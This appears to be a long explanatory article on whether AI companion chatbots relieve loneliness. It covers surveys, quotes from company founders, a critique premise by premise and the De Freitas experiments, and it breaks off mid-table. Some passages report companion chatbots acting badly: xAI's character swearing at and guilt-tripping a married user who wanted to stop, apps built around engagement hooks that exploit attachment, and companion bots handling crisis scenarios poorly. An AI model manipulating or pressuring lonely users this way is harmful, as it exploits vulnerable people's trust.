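# AI companions for lonely people: the reasons given for them and the evidence

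## What companion chatbots are and how loneliness is measured

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company presents as a friend, partner or confidant, with a lasting persona and a memory of the user. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are well-known examples. Users write or speak to a character, often one they have named, and get an answer at any hour. Companies defend these products mainly by saying they help lonely people. They and others also say that chatbots give advice about relationships and might discreetly help people who live with an abuser. Critics reply that users may come to depend on the product and that sellers can exploit the attachment. Much of the disagreement depends on studies of users, which use different definitions of a companion and of loneliness.

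### How the product works

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text until it can continue a passage plausibly, one fragment at a time. The model itself has no name or history with anyone, and it keeps no record of the conversation after it replies, so the app supplies all of these. Each time the user sends a message, the app combines a description of the character, notes saved from earlier conversations, the latest exchanges and the new message into a single text, which the model continues with a reply.

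Suppose a woman writes to a character called Mara that work was awful again. The text sent to the model with her message might describe Mara as a dry-humoured illustrator who is fond of the user, and include a saved note that the user's manager keeps cutting her shifts. The reply includes a question about the shifts, so the user feels that Mara remembered. If the company rewrites the description or replaces the model, Mara's manner can change overnight.

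Other features bring users back and earn money. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), lists daily login streaks, points, replies that end in a follow-up question, and digital items to unlock, such as clothes for the character. Some apps send the first message of the day. Companies commonly charge for extras such as voice calls or a romantic mode. *Character.AI*, a risk review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, describes the company as a "third actor" in every conversation because its income depends on users coming back.

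### Companions, assistants and therapy apps

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on the same kind of model as a companion chatbot, but its maker sells it mainly for tasks and information. Makers of clinically tested therapy apps design them to treat a named condition, such as depression, and test them on patients. These tests can show that a treatment falls short. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots trained for mental health treatment in which depression and anxiety had eased after two months, but the benefit was negligible by the third. A companion company's promise of friendship is harder to check, even when its advertising mentions wellbeing.

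Many people use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. A man who has never installed a companion app might tell ChatGPT about his divorce every night, give it a name and think of it as a confidant, while it stores notes about his children between conversations. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2026 who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, broadly defined. Of these, 17% described the AI as somewhat like a friend or confidante, and 19% had given their chatbot a name. ChatGPT was the most-used chatbot for 54% of them, and Character.AI for 1%. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially. Asked about their AI companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model and 19.7% named a dedicated companion app.

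Virginia's legislators had the same difficulty in 2026. One bill covered systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by storing past exchanges, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A second bill's definition was broad enough to include ChatGPT. JCOTS favors the broader definition and considers the distinction meaningless for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design.

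The distinction between general-purpose and companion chatbots still matters for weighing evidence, because products built on similar models can behave very differently. JCOTS reports a test that simulated teenagers in a mental health crisis, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22% of the time. The man with the divorce is using a general-purpose assistant for company, so findings about people like him apply to Replika only as far as the two products are alike in persona, memory and the pressure they put on users to return.

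### How many people use them

Estimates of use range from a few per cent of adults to most of the young, largely because the questions differ. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half used chatbots at all, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. 4% used them for companionship, according to a chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Younger adults seek support more often, according to another chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

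A survey by Rainie and Husser at Elon University gave a much higher figure, classing 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users". They counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of this group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those who turned to one when lonely make up a little over 5% of all adults online, which is close to Pew's 4%.

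A third of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. Eight percent did so weekly and 4% daily. According to JCOTS, only 5% of those who used AI for emotional support had used a product marketed for companionship.

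*Me, myself and AI* (2025), by the British think tank Autonomy, reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. A figure that high probably includes a lot of ChatGPT use. In a 2025 survey of British 13- to 17-year-olds cited by JCOTS, 79% had used an AI companion, and their preferred companion was ChatGPT. Surveys that ask narrower questions get lower figures among teenagers too. Pew reported in February 2026 that 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

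### Loneliness, isolation, solitude and wellbeing

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer social connection than one wants. It differs from social isolation, which is having few contacts with other people, whether or not one minds. An outsider can count a person's contacts but must rely on the person to report distress. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) makes the same distinction and estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide.

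People can be lonely without being isolated, or isolated without being lonely. A nurse who spends her days with colleagues and her evenings with her husband and two children may still be lonely because she has nobody she can tell what frightens her. A retired farmer who sees one neighbour a week is isolated, but he isn't lonely if that is all the company he wants. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a British study of about 4,500 people who were isolated, lonely or both. Only around 9% were both, and most were lonely without any obvious shortage of contact. More conversation may not help people like the nurse, who already have plenty.

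Solitude is different from loneliness. Weinstein, Hansen and Nguyen (2022), in *Definitions of Solitude in Everyday Life*, interviewed 60 adults and concluded that solitude is a state in which a person's main relationship is with herself. Being physically alone helps but is not essential. Their example is a woman dining alone in a restaurant, who may have a large family and a full diary and be enjoying an hour in which nobody expects anything of her. The definition also excludes active contact through technology, so an evening alone with a chatbot fits it badly, although the study did not cover chatbots.

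Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going by their own report, including mood, satisfaction, purpose and relationships. It is broader than loneliness or isolation. A woman with devoted friends and constant back pain may report low wellbeing while being neither lonely nor isolated. So an improvement in users' moods after they chat with a companion does not show that they are less lonely.

### Measuring loneliness

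Researchers can ask people how often they feel lonely, but some people will not admit to it or do not use the word for what they feel. The usual alternative is a set of questions that mostly avoid the word. The best known is the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* describes the current version as having 20 items, such as how often the respondent feels a lack of companionship. Answers run from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Nine items describe the opposite of loneliness, so researchers reverse the scores for those items before adding up all 20. Totals run from 20 to 80.

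Twenty questions are too many for most national surveys, so in 2004 Mary Elizabeth Hughes and three colleagues cut the scale to three: how often do you feel that you lack companionship, how often do you feel left out, and how often do you feel isolated from others? Many studies call this the UCLA three-item scale, though *Measuring loneliness*, guidance from the UK's Office for National Statistics, says this is not its official name. Scores on the short and long forms are closely correlated. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* gives a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

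On the three-item form, each answer scores 1 (hardly ever), 2 (some of the time) or 3 (often), for a total between 3 and 9. Researchers then choose the score at which a person counts as lonely. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of older Canadians, used a cutoff of 5 because roughly the top fifth of its sample scored 5 or higher. By that cutoff, a person who sometimes lacks companionship, sometimes feels left out and hardly ever feels isolated scores 5 and counts as lonely.

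Choices like this change the totals considerably. The Health Foundation's *The missing lonely* discusses UK data in which 9% of people were lonely by the direct question and 13% by the indirect ones. Results from the direct question also depend on which answers count as lonely. According to BMJ Group in December 2025, almost one British adult in ten feels lonely "often or always", but nearly half do if "sometimes" and "occasionally" are included.

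Experiments with chatbots often use a quicker measure, in which people give a single rating of how lonely they feel right now, perhaps from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Psychologists call this state loneliness. The UCLA questions are about how often a person has certain feelings, so they measure something more stable. *Hikikomori in the Middle East* cites a correlation of 0.71 between older people's scores on two occasions, so those who score high the first time mostly score high the second time.

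A widower might rate his loneliness at 70 at nine in the evening, talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, and then rate it at 55. That relief is real, but if he is back at 70 every evening, he will still answer at the end of the month that he often lacks companionship. Repeated relief might also reduce his lasting loneliness, for example if he sleeps better and starts calling his sister again. The before-and-after ratings can't show which has happened, so researchers have to measure lasting loneliness again weeks later, preferably not right after a chat.

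Chatbots also make the scale ambiguous in a way its designers had no reason to foresee. A devoted user may answer that he hardly ever lacks companionship because he is thinking of his chatbot. His score then falls even though his relationships with other people have not changed. Whether he is less lonely or the questionnaire is flawed depends partly on what one thinks companionship is.

### Reading the studies

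In a randomised experiment, researchers might recruit 200 lonely adults and randomly assign 100 to talk to a companion chatbot every evening for four weeks and the other 100 to write a diary. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should start out alike in age, temperament and everything else, apart from chance differences. If the groups later differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot. Writing a diary is the control condition, the activity they compare the chatbot with.

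Both groups start with an average of 50 on the 20-item scale. Four weeks later, the chatbot users average 46 and the diary writers 48, so the chatbot's effect compared with a diary is 2 points. Without the diary group, the researchers would have reported a drop of 4 points. The diary writers' scores fell by 2 points without a chatbot, perhaps because people tend to volunteer for such studies when they feel worst and then drift back towards their usual level, or because the diary helped a little.

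Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how much people's scores already vary. A standardised effect takes this into account by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the standard deviation is 10, the effect is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.2, about 58 in every 100 chatbot users would end up less lonely than the average diary writer, compared with 50 if the chatbot made no difference. Standardised effects also let researchers compare studies that used different scales.

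Even that small effect would be uncertain, because with 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 2 points or more about one time in six. To detect an effect of this size reliably, the researchers would need nearly 400 people per group.

The control condition matters as much as the result. A chatbot that reduces loneliness more than doing nothing for an evening may reduce it no more than writing in a diary, and less than phoning a friend. All three comparisons could be accurate, but a seller would prefer to quote the first because it is the most favorable.

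A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once. The experiment above is both longitudinal and randomised, but in many longitudinal studies the participants choose for themselves how much to use a chatbot. Such a study can show that heavy use in January came before greater loneliness in June, but it is much harder to show that the use caused the loneliness. For example, a man whose marriage is failing in January may both chat more that winter and be lonelier by the summer. Long studies also lose participants. If most of those who leave were disappointed with the chatbot, the results from those who remain will make it look better than it was.

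## The loneliness argument, premise by premise

Companies rarely set out the loneliness argument in full. Parts of it appear in interviews, launch posts and advertisements, and company leaders do not all rely on the same parts.

### What sellers have said

Noam Shazeer, co-founder and then chief executive of Character.AI, gave an early version of the argument in September 2023 to Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm a16z. "There are billions of lonely people out here," he said in Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), and he called their loneliness "a cool first use case for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can). He also had a practical reason to start with friends. A chatbot doctor would be slow to launch because false medical information is dangerous, but "friends you can do really fast". He called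 a friend "just entertainment" and asked what standard anyone holds a comic book to. These remarks are hard to combine, because relief from loneliness is a benefit that researchers can look for and fail to find, and comic-book publishers don't promise that benefit.

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, traces the app to her lonely childhood as an only child in Moscow. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, she told Labenz and Torenberg in 2023 that she had wanted to make people "feel a little bit less alone". By October 2025, when the journalist Rödder interviewed her in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, she had stepped down as chief executive and was advising the company. When Rödder suggested that such apps isolate people, Kuyda replied that the loneliness epidemic came before companion apps and that "we can use them to get out of it again".

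In April 2025 the podcaster Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, asked Meta's chief executive how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy. Zuckerberg gave most of the loneliness argument in his answer. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, that AI will probably not replace in-person contact, and that people know what is valuable in their own lives.

Avi Schiffmann sells Friend, a $129 pendant that listens to its wearer's day and sends text messages about it. His July 2024 launch post began "Friend is an expression of how lonely I've felt", according to Dezeen's *Wearable Friend device aims to fight loneliness with AI companionship*. Two weeks later he told Roytburg (2024), in *Meet the Harvard dropout who made an AI necklace*, that the world was growing more isolated and lonely, and that products like his would "step up to the plate" as therapist,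 priest, parent or friend. He has also spoken of making an "Ozempic for loneliness", according to The Spectator's *Can an AI friend solve the loneliness epidemic?*

Schiffmann's advertisements have a different appeal. Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti*, reported that Schiffmann spent $1 million in autumn 2025 on a campaign that put 11,000 advertisements in the New York subway. The slogans included "I'll never bail on dinner plans" and "I'll never leave dirty dishes in the sink". These promises are useful mainly to people who already have friends and flatmates and find them trying.

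Some sellers barely mention loneliness. Conger reports in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that Musk's company xAI released two sexually explicit characters in July 2025, and that Musk predicted they would strengthen people's real-world ties and raise the birth rate. Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi, told her that many of his users are divorced or widowed.

### The argument in full

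Together, these statements suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Many people are lonely.
2. Human company will not reach them.
3. A companion chatbot relieves their loneliness.
4. It does not replace human contact.
5. Users are the best judges of what helps them.

Therefore, offering companion chatbots is justified.

Zuckerberg comes closest to asserting all five premises, though he was describing what Meta hoped to build and said little about why people could not find company elsewhere. Kuyda addresses that question in her descriptions of users. The case for premises 3 and 4 depends on experiments and long studies of users. The case for the other three depends on surveys, what else might help lonely people, and how well people can judge the effects of their own habits.

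"Justified" here might mean merely that nobody should stop an adult from buying a companion chatbot, or it might mean that the product is a good answer to loneliness, one that a doctor could recommend or a council could pay for. Showing the first does not establish the second, because plenty of things that adults may buy do them no particular good.

### Three friends, or fifteen

Zuckerberg's figures spread widely after the interview, but he was less sure of them than the edited transcript suggests. In the clip that SFist (2025) quotes, he said "I think it's fewer than three friends", and the transcript omits the "I think". He named no source for either number.

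The lower figure most likely comes from one of two surveys. In July 2023, the Pew Research Center asked 5,057 American adults how many close friends they had, not counting family. According to its *American Trends Panel Wave 131 July 2023 Final Topline* (2023), 29% had fewer than three. The median was four, and the mean was at least about 4.2, even if everyone who answered "10 or more" had exactly ten. By either measure, the average American has more than three close friends, and Zuckerberg spoke of friends in general, a broader group.

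The other survey comes from the Survey Center on American Life, part of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *The State of American Friendship* (Cox, 2021) reports that 49% of 2,019 adults had three or fewer close friends in May 2021. This finding is easy to misremember as "the average American has fewer than three friends".

| Survey of US adults | No close friends | Three or fewer, including none | Ten or more |
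|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, as cited by Cox | 3% | 27% | 33% |
| Cox, May 2021 | 12% | 49% | 13% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2023 | 8% | 47% | 13% |

The source of Zuckerberg's figure of 15 is harder to trace. Neither Cox nor Pew reports how many friends people would like to have. *Men's Social Circles are Shrinking* (Survey Center on American Life, 2021) reports that 15% of men in Cox's survey had no close friends, but any link between that percentage and Zuckerberg's number is a guess.

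Surveys of people's satisfaction with their friendships give some support to his claim of unmet demand. In Cox's survey, 51% were very or completely satisfied with the number of friends they had, 30% were somewhat satisfied, and 17% were not too satisfied or not at all satisfied. *The American Friendship Project* (Pennington, Hall and colleagues, 2024) surveyed national samples of more than 2,000 adults in both 2022 and 2023. Over 75% were satisfied with the number of friends they had, but over 40% wanted to be closer to those friends.

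Having few friends also doesn't reliably indicate that someone wants more. Among Cox's respondents, 29% of those with no close friends were very or completely satisfied with the number they had, while a quarter of those with ten or more were not.

Even an accurate figure for the shortage of friends wouldn't show that chatbots can fill it, as Zuckerberg's argument requires. If a woman has three friends and wants five, she wants two more people who will come to her birthday, ask for her help when they move house and remember her mother. A chatbot meets that want only if she considers it a friend. It might give her something else, such as someone to talk to at midnight, but evidence that people want friends isn't evidence that they want that.

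### How many people are lonely, and whether the number has risen

None of this undermines premise 1. The World Health Organization estimates that one person in six is lonely, which is well over a billion people and only a little short of Shazeer's "billions". Pennington and colleagues' respondents averaged about 5.3 on the three-item UCLA scale in 2023, above the Canadian study's cutoff of 5 for loneliness. A stricter cutoff would count fewer people as lonely, but no plausible one would make the group small.

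Sellers often add that loneliness is growing. Kuyda called it an epidemic, as the US Surgeon General did in 2023, and Schiffmann described a world becoming steadily lonelier. The most striking evidence is the decline since 1990 in the number of close friends Americans have. In two surveys taken two years apart, one during the pandemic and one after its worst phase, nearly half of Americans had three or fewer.

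Pennington and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite the sociologist Claude Fischer, who examined national surveys from 1970 to 2010 and found that Americans were no more likely to be friendless at the end of that period than at the start. In their own samples, fewer than 3% had no friends. They attribute much of the reported rise in friendlessness to how researchers ask about it. When respondents said they had no friends, the team asked about people they had regular, pleasant contact with, and most of those named turned out to be friends of some sort. The team also let respondents count relatives, which Pew did not.

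Pennington and colleagues' surveys show, by accident, how much the way a question is asked can change the answer. In 2022, respondents first had to describe what makes someone a friend and then list their friends by name, and about a third listed five or more. In 2023, they first picked a total from a scale that went up to "51+", and about three quarters then listed five or more. The surveys were eleven months apart, which is too short a time for Americans to have made that many new friends. The team suspects that defining friendship made people choosier, while giving a large total first made them feel obliged to supply the names. A comparison between 1990 and 2021 could contain the same kind of error, although the fall in the share of people with ten or more close friends, from 33% to 13%, is large for an effect of wording.

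Besides, having fewer friends doesn't necessarily make people lonelier, and none of these surveys tracked loneliness over decades. It is well established that a great many people are lonely, but on this evidence it is uncertain whether loneliness is more common than in 1990. Premise 1 holds either way, because lonely people are no better off if the rate has stayed the same. The trend matters more to a seller who wants to argue that the old ways of finding company have stopped working and something new must replace them.

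### Whether human company can reach lonely people

Kuyda's account of her users is the best case for premise 2. In 2023 she told Labenz and Torenberg about widowers in their sixties and seventies, disabled people, people caring for a relative, and gay people who could not come out in the towns where they lived. These people face different obstacles, and advice to join a club would be glib for some of them. A carer may have friends but no free evening, and a closeted man may see people every day but be unable to tell any of them who he loves.

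Poverty is another obstacle. The polling company YouGov found that 12% of Americans in its lowest income group have no close friends, compared with 4% in the highest. Making friends also gets harder with age. In Cox's survey, 31% of older people had not made a new friend for at least five years.

For most lonely people, though, the premise is doubtful. Bennett reports that in Britain and America the young are now lonelier than the old, and young people are usually surrounded by others in the same position. The British study she described earlier found that most lonely people had no obvious shortage of contact. Their difficulty resembles that of the 40% of people in the American Friendship Project who wanted to be closer to friends they already had. Nearly half of the friends in that project lived in the same town or neighbourhood as the person who named them.

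New friendships are fairly common too. Cox found that 46% of Americans had made a new friend in the previous twelve months, a period mostly during the pandemic. In Pennington and colleagues' 2023 sample, the figure was 52%. But about one in eight people in that sample had not made a new friend for more than eight years, or had never made one, though some of them may not want new friends.

Premise 2 also assumes that nobody could do more to bring people together, but one experiment suggests that doing so may take little effort. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia and colleagues, including the happiness researcher Elizabeth Dunn. They divided nearly 300 first-term students into three groups. For two weeks, students in one group texted with a randomly chosen stranger who was also a first-year student, those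 in another chatted with a supportive chatbot, and those in the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became measurably less lonely.

The human remedy in this trial required only someone to pair people up, with no therapist, premises or shared interests. But first-year students are among the easiest lonely people to help, because they are similar in age, arrive in the same week, and are nearly all looking for friends. A trial with 80-year-old widowers might have quite different results. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether any of the pairs became friends.

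Technology can also help people who are hard to visit talk to other people. Bennett describes a study by Valerie Jones of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, who gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Over three months their loneliness fell slightly, and it fell further among those whose device had a screen for video calls. One man in his sixties used his to call his niece. The study is small and can't separate the effect of talking to the device from the effect of talking to people through it, but the extra benefit of the screen suggests that some of the relief came from people.

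A seller can reasonably reply that premise 2 is only that human company *will not* reach these people, which may be true even if it easily could. Li had to recruit the students, pair them and ask them to write. Nobody normally does this for a lonely clerk in Leeds, and he would be foolish to refuse a chatbot tonight because a better-organised society would have found him a friend. This reply is a good defence of selling to the clerk, but a weak defence of a health service that buys chatbots instead of paying for someone to pair people up, because the service's own decision then keeps human company away.

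### Whether users are the best judges

Proponents rely heavily on premise 5 when the other evidence is thin. Kuyda used it when Rödder suggested that charging for intimate features might tie users more closely to the app, replying, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" Zuckerberg stated it as a rule of product design. He told Patel that when he thinks something people do is bad for them and they think it is valuable, most of the time "they're right and you're wrong".

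Patel largely shared this outlook, but he doubted that people who use TikTok would say they were happy with the time they spend on it. Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want. This does not fully address Patel's doubt, because someone can know that she would rather be asleep and still be watching videos at one in the morning.

People can use a product heavily while wishing they didn't, as with cigarettes and slot machines. Many smokers rightly wish they had never started but keep buying cigarettes. Heavy use therefore doesn't prove that users value a product. Wang told Shazeer that people on Character.AI spent an average of two hours a day on it, and Schiffmann claims that the median wearer of Friend sends it 238 messages a day. Those figures could equally reflect delight or a habit users would like to break.

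Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a centre for responsible technology at Brown University, told Roytburg that Friend's pendant was like the radium necklaces of the early twentieth century. People bought them as fashionable aids to wellness, and the deaths from cancer came decades later. He complained that companies were bringing "intimacy machines" into people's lives with no evidence that they were safe or helpful. A woman who enjoyed her radium pendant in 1920 was right about the enjoyment, but she could not have known from that experience that the pendant was dangerous.

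A user knows whether he feels lonely, but he is less able to judge what made him more or less so. A man might move to a new city, talk to a chatbot every night and feel less lonely by spring. He may credit the chatbot, but most people settle in by then anyway. Without it, he might have been bored enough in the evenings to accept a colleague's invitation to play football. He can't tell whether the chatbot helped because he can't compare his life with the one he would have had without it.

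Direct evidence of regret about companion chatbots is still scarce. Conger interviewed Carlos, a married man who talked to xAI's character Ani four or five times a day and came to regret the sexual conversations. When he told the chatbot he was married and wanted to stop the intimacy, it swore at him and acted jealous, and he deleted the chat history. Conger also interviewed a woman who talks to another xAI character daily, sometimes for hours. She already had a job and friends, and she says the chatbot has made her happier and more creative. We can't tell from two interviews which experience is more common.

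The anti-paternalist, who holds that outsiders should not overrule an adult's choices for her own good, has a strong reply to all of this. Calling users the best judges of what helps them means only that they make fewer mistakes than someone else would make for them. A regulator has never met the widower and doesn't know what his evenings used to be like. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Any freedom worth having also brings some regret. People regret marriages, degrees and their children's names, and no one concludes that the state should have chosen for them.

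The reply is even stronger for Kuyda's closeted users. A closeted man's neighbours and relatives may be sure they know what is good for him, and that certainty is why he is alone. If he talks to a chatbot about the boyfriend he would like to have, a rule based on respectable opinion about healthy relationships would take away the one conversation in which he can be honest. Zuckerberg expects the stigma around AI relationships to fade as people find words for what they get from them. He may be wrong, but majorities have often mistaken unfamiliar comforts for harmful ones.

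Even Carlos's case partly supports this side, because he noticed that the conversations were bad for him and stopped without anyone's permission or help.

A ban on sales to adults would be hard to defend against this reply, at least on the evidence of regret gathered so far. But the reply applies only to adults, and only if they can learn what is known about the product and the seller is not manipulating their judgement to keep them subscribed. It also makes the rest of the argument unnecessary. If an adult may buy a companion chatbot simply because she wants one, it does not matter whether she is lonely, whether people could reach her or whether the chatbot works. But a seller who says that the product *helps lonely people* is making a claim about cause and effect, which customers' confidence can't settle.

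### A housebound woman with no visitors

Imagine Irene, an 81-year-old woman who can no longer manage the stairs from her third-floor flat. Her husband and her friends have died, and she has no children. Nobody visits or calls, and a driver leaves her shopping outside the door. She is lonely and of sound mind. She talks to a companion chatbot on a tablet every evening and says it is the best part of her day.

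Few critics would want to take Irene's tablet away. Premise 1 holds because she is lonely, and premise 2 holds because the story rules out company. Premise 4 is safest in her case, since the chatbot can't replace human contact that she doesn't have. She is also the best judge of how her evenings feel, and she has no relative or nurse who could claim to know better.

Irene's case doesn't support premise 3, because the story simply assumes that she enjoys the chatbot. Someone else in her position might find it hollow and switch it off after a week. But even very little relief is enough to justify offering it to her. If the chatbot comforts her for an hour each evening and leaves her as lonely as ever the next morning, that hour is still better than an hour of silence. It would not be enough for a good life by Kuyda's own standard, since she told Labenz and Torenberg that she doesn't think anyone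 will be happy with a virtual friend and nobody else.

Small changes to the story weaken the argument. If Irene has a niece who would gladly talk to her by video, the most useful thing on the tablet may be video calling. If she is on a six-week waiting list for a volunteer visitor, the chatbot is a stopgap, which is harmless unless she cancels the visitor when her turn comes. If the council used to send someone every Thursday and stopped because residents now have chatbots, she lacks company because of the chatbot, and the council can't justify ending the visits by pointing to the isolation that resulted.

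Most customers differ from Irene far more than this. Kuyda said in 2023 that Replika's biggest audience was aged 18 to 25 and that perhaps 40% of users wanted a romantic partner. In 2025 she said that most were over 30. Some users are surely like Irene, since Kuyda also mentioned many disabled users, but a 22-year-old who wants a girlfriend is not cut off from human company in the same way, and neither are the commuters who read Schiffmann's posters. Only a fifth of the users in the Elon University survey had turned to a chatbot when lonely, so even premise 1 is irrelevant for many of the rest.

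A seller might answer that a company can't check who is housebound, and that a product that helps Irene and harms nobody else needs no further justification. That is fair, but the argument now depends on the product harming nobody else. Irene had no friends to lose, so her case can't show whether the chatbot makes the 22-year-old lose friends he has or miss out on friends he could soon make.

Irene's isolation may also make the product riskier for her than for him. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, who argue that companion chatbots could deepen social inequality. People with plenty of friends can use a chatbot for practice, while people with none may make it their whole social life. Zhang Qiyang warns that those who most need human support could be the most exposed to harm. If the chatbot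 encouraged Irene's fears or talked her out of seeing a doctor, nobody would be there to notice. The obvious precaution is for someone to look in on her regularly, and a service that can arrange that can also arrange human company for her.

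## Whether chatbots relieve loneliness over minutes, days and weeks

Premise 3 of the loneliness argument, that a companion chatbot makes lonely people less lonely, is the easiest of the five to test by experiment. The experiments so far have lasted from 15 minutes to six weeks. In the shortest, people felt less lonely right after a chat, but in most of the longer ones, researchers have not found that weeks of chatting made people less lonely.

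### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Replika's chief executive and her investors told a group of business researchers that lonely people used the app and that it made them less lonely. The best-known experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), tested this claim. A revised version with the same title appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026.

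In April 2023 the team recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them different ways to spend 15 minutes. Some chatted with an AI companion called Jessie, which ran on a version of GPT-3, now a very old model. Others chatted with the same program after the researchers told them it was a person. The rest chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone answered the three UCLA questions before and after, based on how they felt at that moment. Higher scores meant more loneliness.

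| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| AI companion they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot and the human stranger each reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People in the AI companion group felt less lonely even though they knew from their instructions that Jessie was an AI. Loneliness fell more among people who thought Jessie was a person, but this result is hard to interpret. Only 37% of those told that Jessie was a person believed it, the researchers left out the rest, and those who believed it may be unusual in other ways.

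De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot worked "on par only with interacting with another person", but the groups were too small to show that. With about 50 people in each, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between chatbot and human only if it was larger than half a standard deviation. The comparison with YouTube is also uncertain. The fall in loneliness among the 37 people who watched videos narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger group might well have shown that videos help a little too.

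The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 people for failing comprehension checks, which would normally be a serious concern. Most of them had failed a confusing question about what the survey had asked, and the results remained significant and in the same direction when the researchers included those people.

Answering questions about loneliness before a chat may also prime people to notice an improvement afterwards. To check, the team ran an experiment with 713 people who answered the questions only after their chat. Those who had talked to the companion had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 in the control group. This was a weak comparison, though, because the control group had spent 15 minutes with a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

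People about to talk to the AI companion also expected to feel lonelier and less connected afterwards than they actually felt. So a sceptic who has never tried a companion chatbot may be wrong about how a first conversation would feel, just as a regular user may be wrong about how a year of conversations has affected them.

### A week of daily chats

In April 2024 the same team ran a longer version with GPT-4 and a memory that carried details from one day to the next. One group chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group rated their loneliness once a day and did nothing else. 314 chatbot users and 362 controls finished all seven days.

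The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant for the rest of the week. But the controls, who had no chatbot, also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day, and loneliness fell no faster from day to day among chatbot users. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that being asked daily about one's feelings may itself seem caring.

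A typical chat lowered a user's loneliness rating by about 6 points, but ratings fell by only about a point from one day to the next, so most of the relief must have worn off before the next session. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) accepts this reading of his own experiment, writing that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions". Hermann, a marketing professor who did not take part in the research, told Schoenberger that it was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

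The team did find that chatbot users were less lonely than controls on four of the seven days, with smaller gaps on the other three. But that comparison uses the ratings people gave just after a chat, when they were likely to feel best, whereas a test of lasting relief would use the ratings they gave just before a chat. The chatbot users also spent about 20 minutes a day on the study, while the controls spent less than two, and any pleasant activity of the same length as the chats might have worked as well. The longer task also led more people to drop out (23% of the chatbot group, compared with 14% of controls), although the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

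### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think that feeling heard explains most of the relief from loneliness that chatbots provide. They define it as the sense that one's words were received with attention, empathy and respect. Replika's App Store page promised that the app was "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you", but De Freitas and colleagues describe these systems as incapable of real caring.

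To test the idea, they assigned 1,381 people to chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. The first, called Jessie, was warm and caring. The second, an AI assistant, helped with any topic in a formal, unemotional style. The third handled only grammar, sums and unit conversion.

| Chatbot | Feeling heard (out of 100) | Fall in loneliness |
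|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 70.6 | 8.7 |
| Unemotional assistant | 24.9 | 2.1 |
| Grammar and sums only | 11.5 | −0.5 (a slight rise) |

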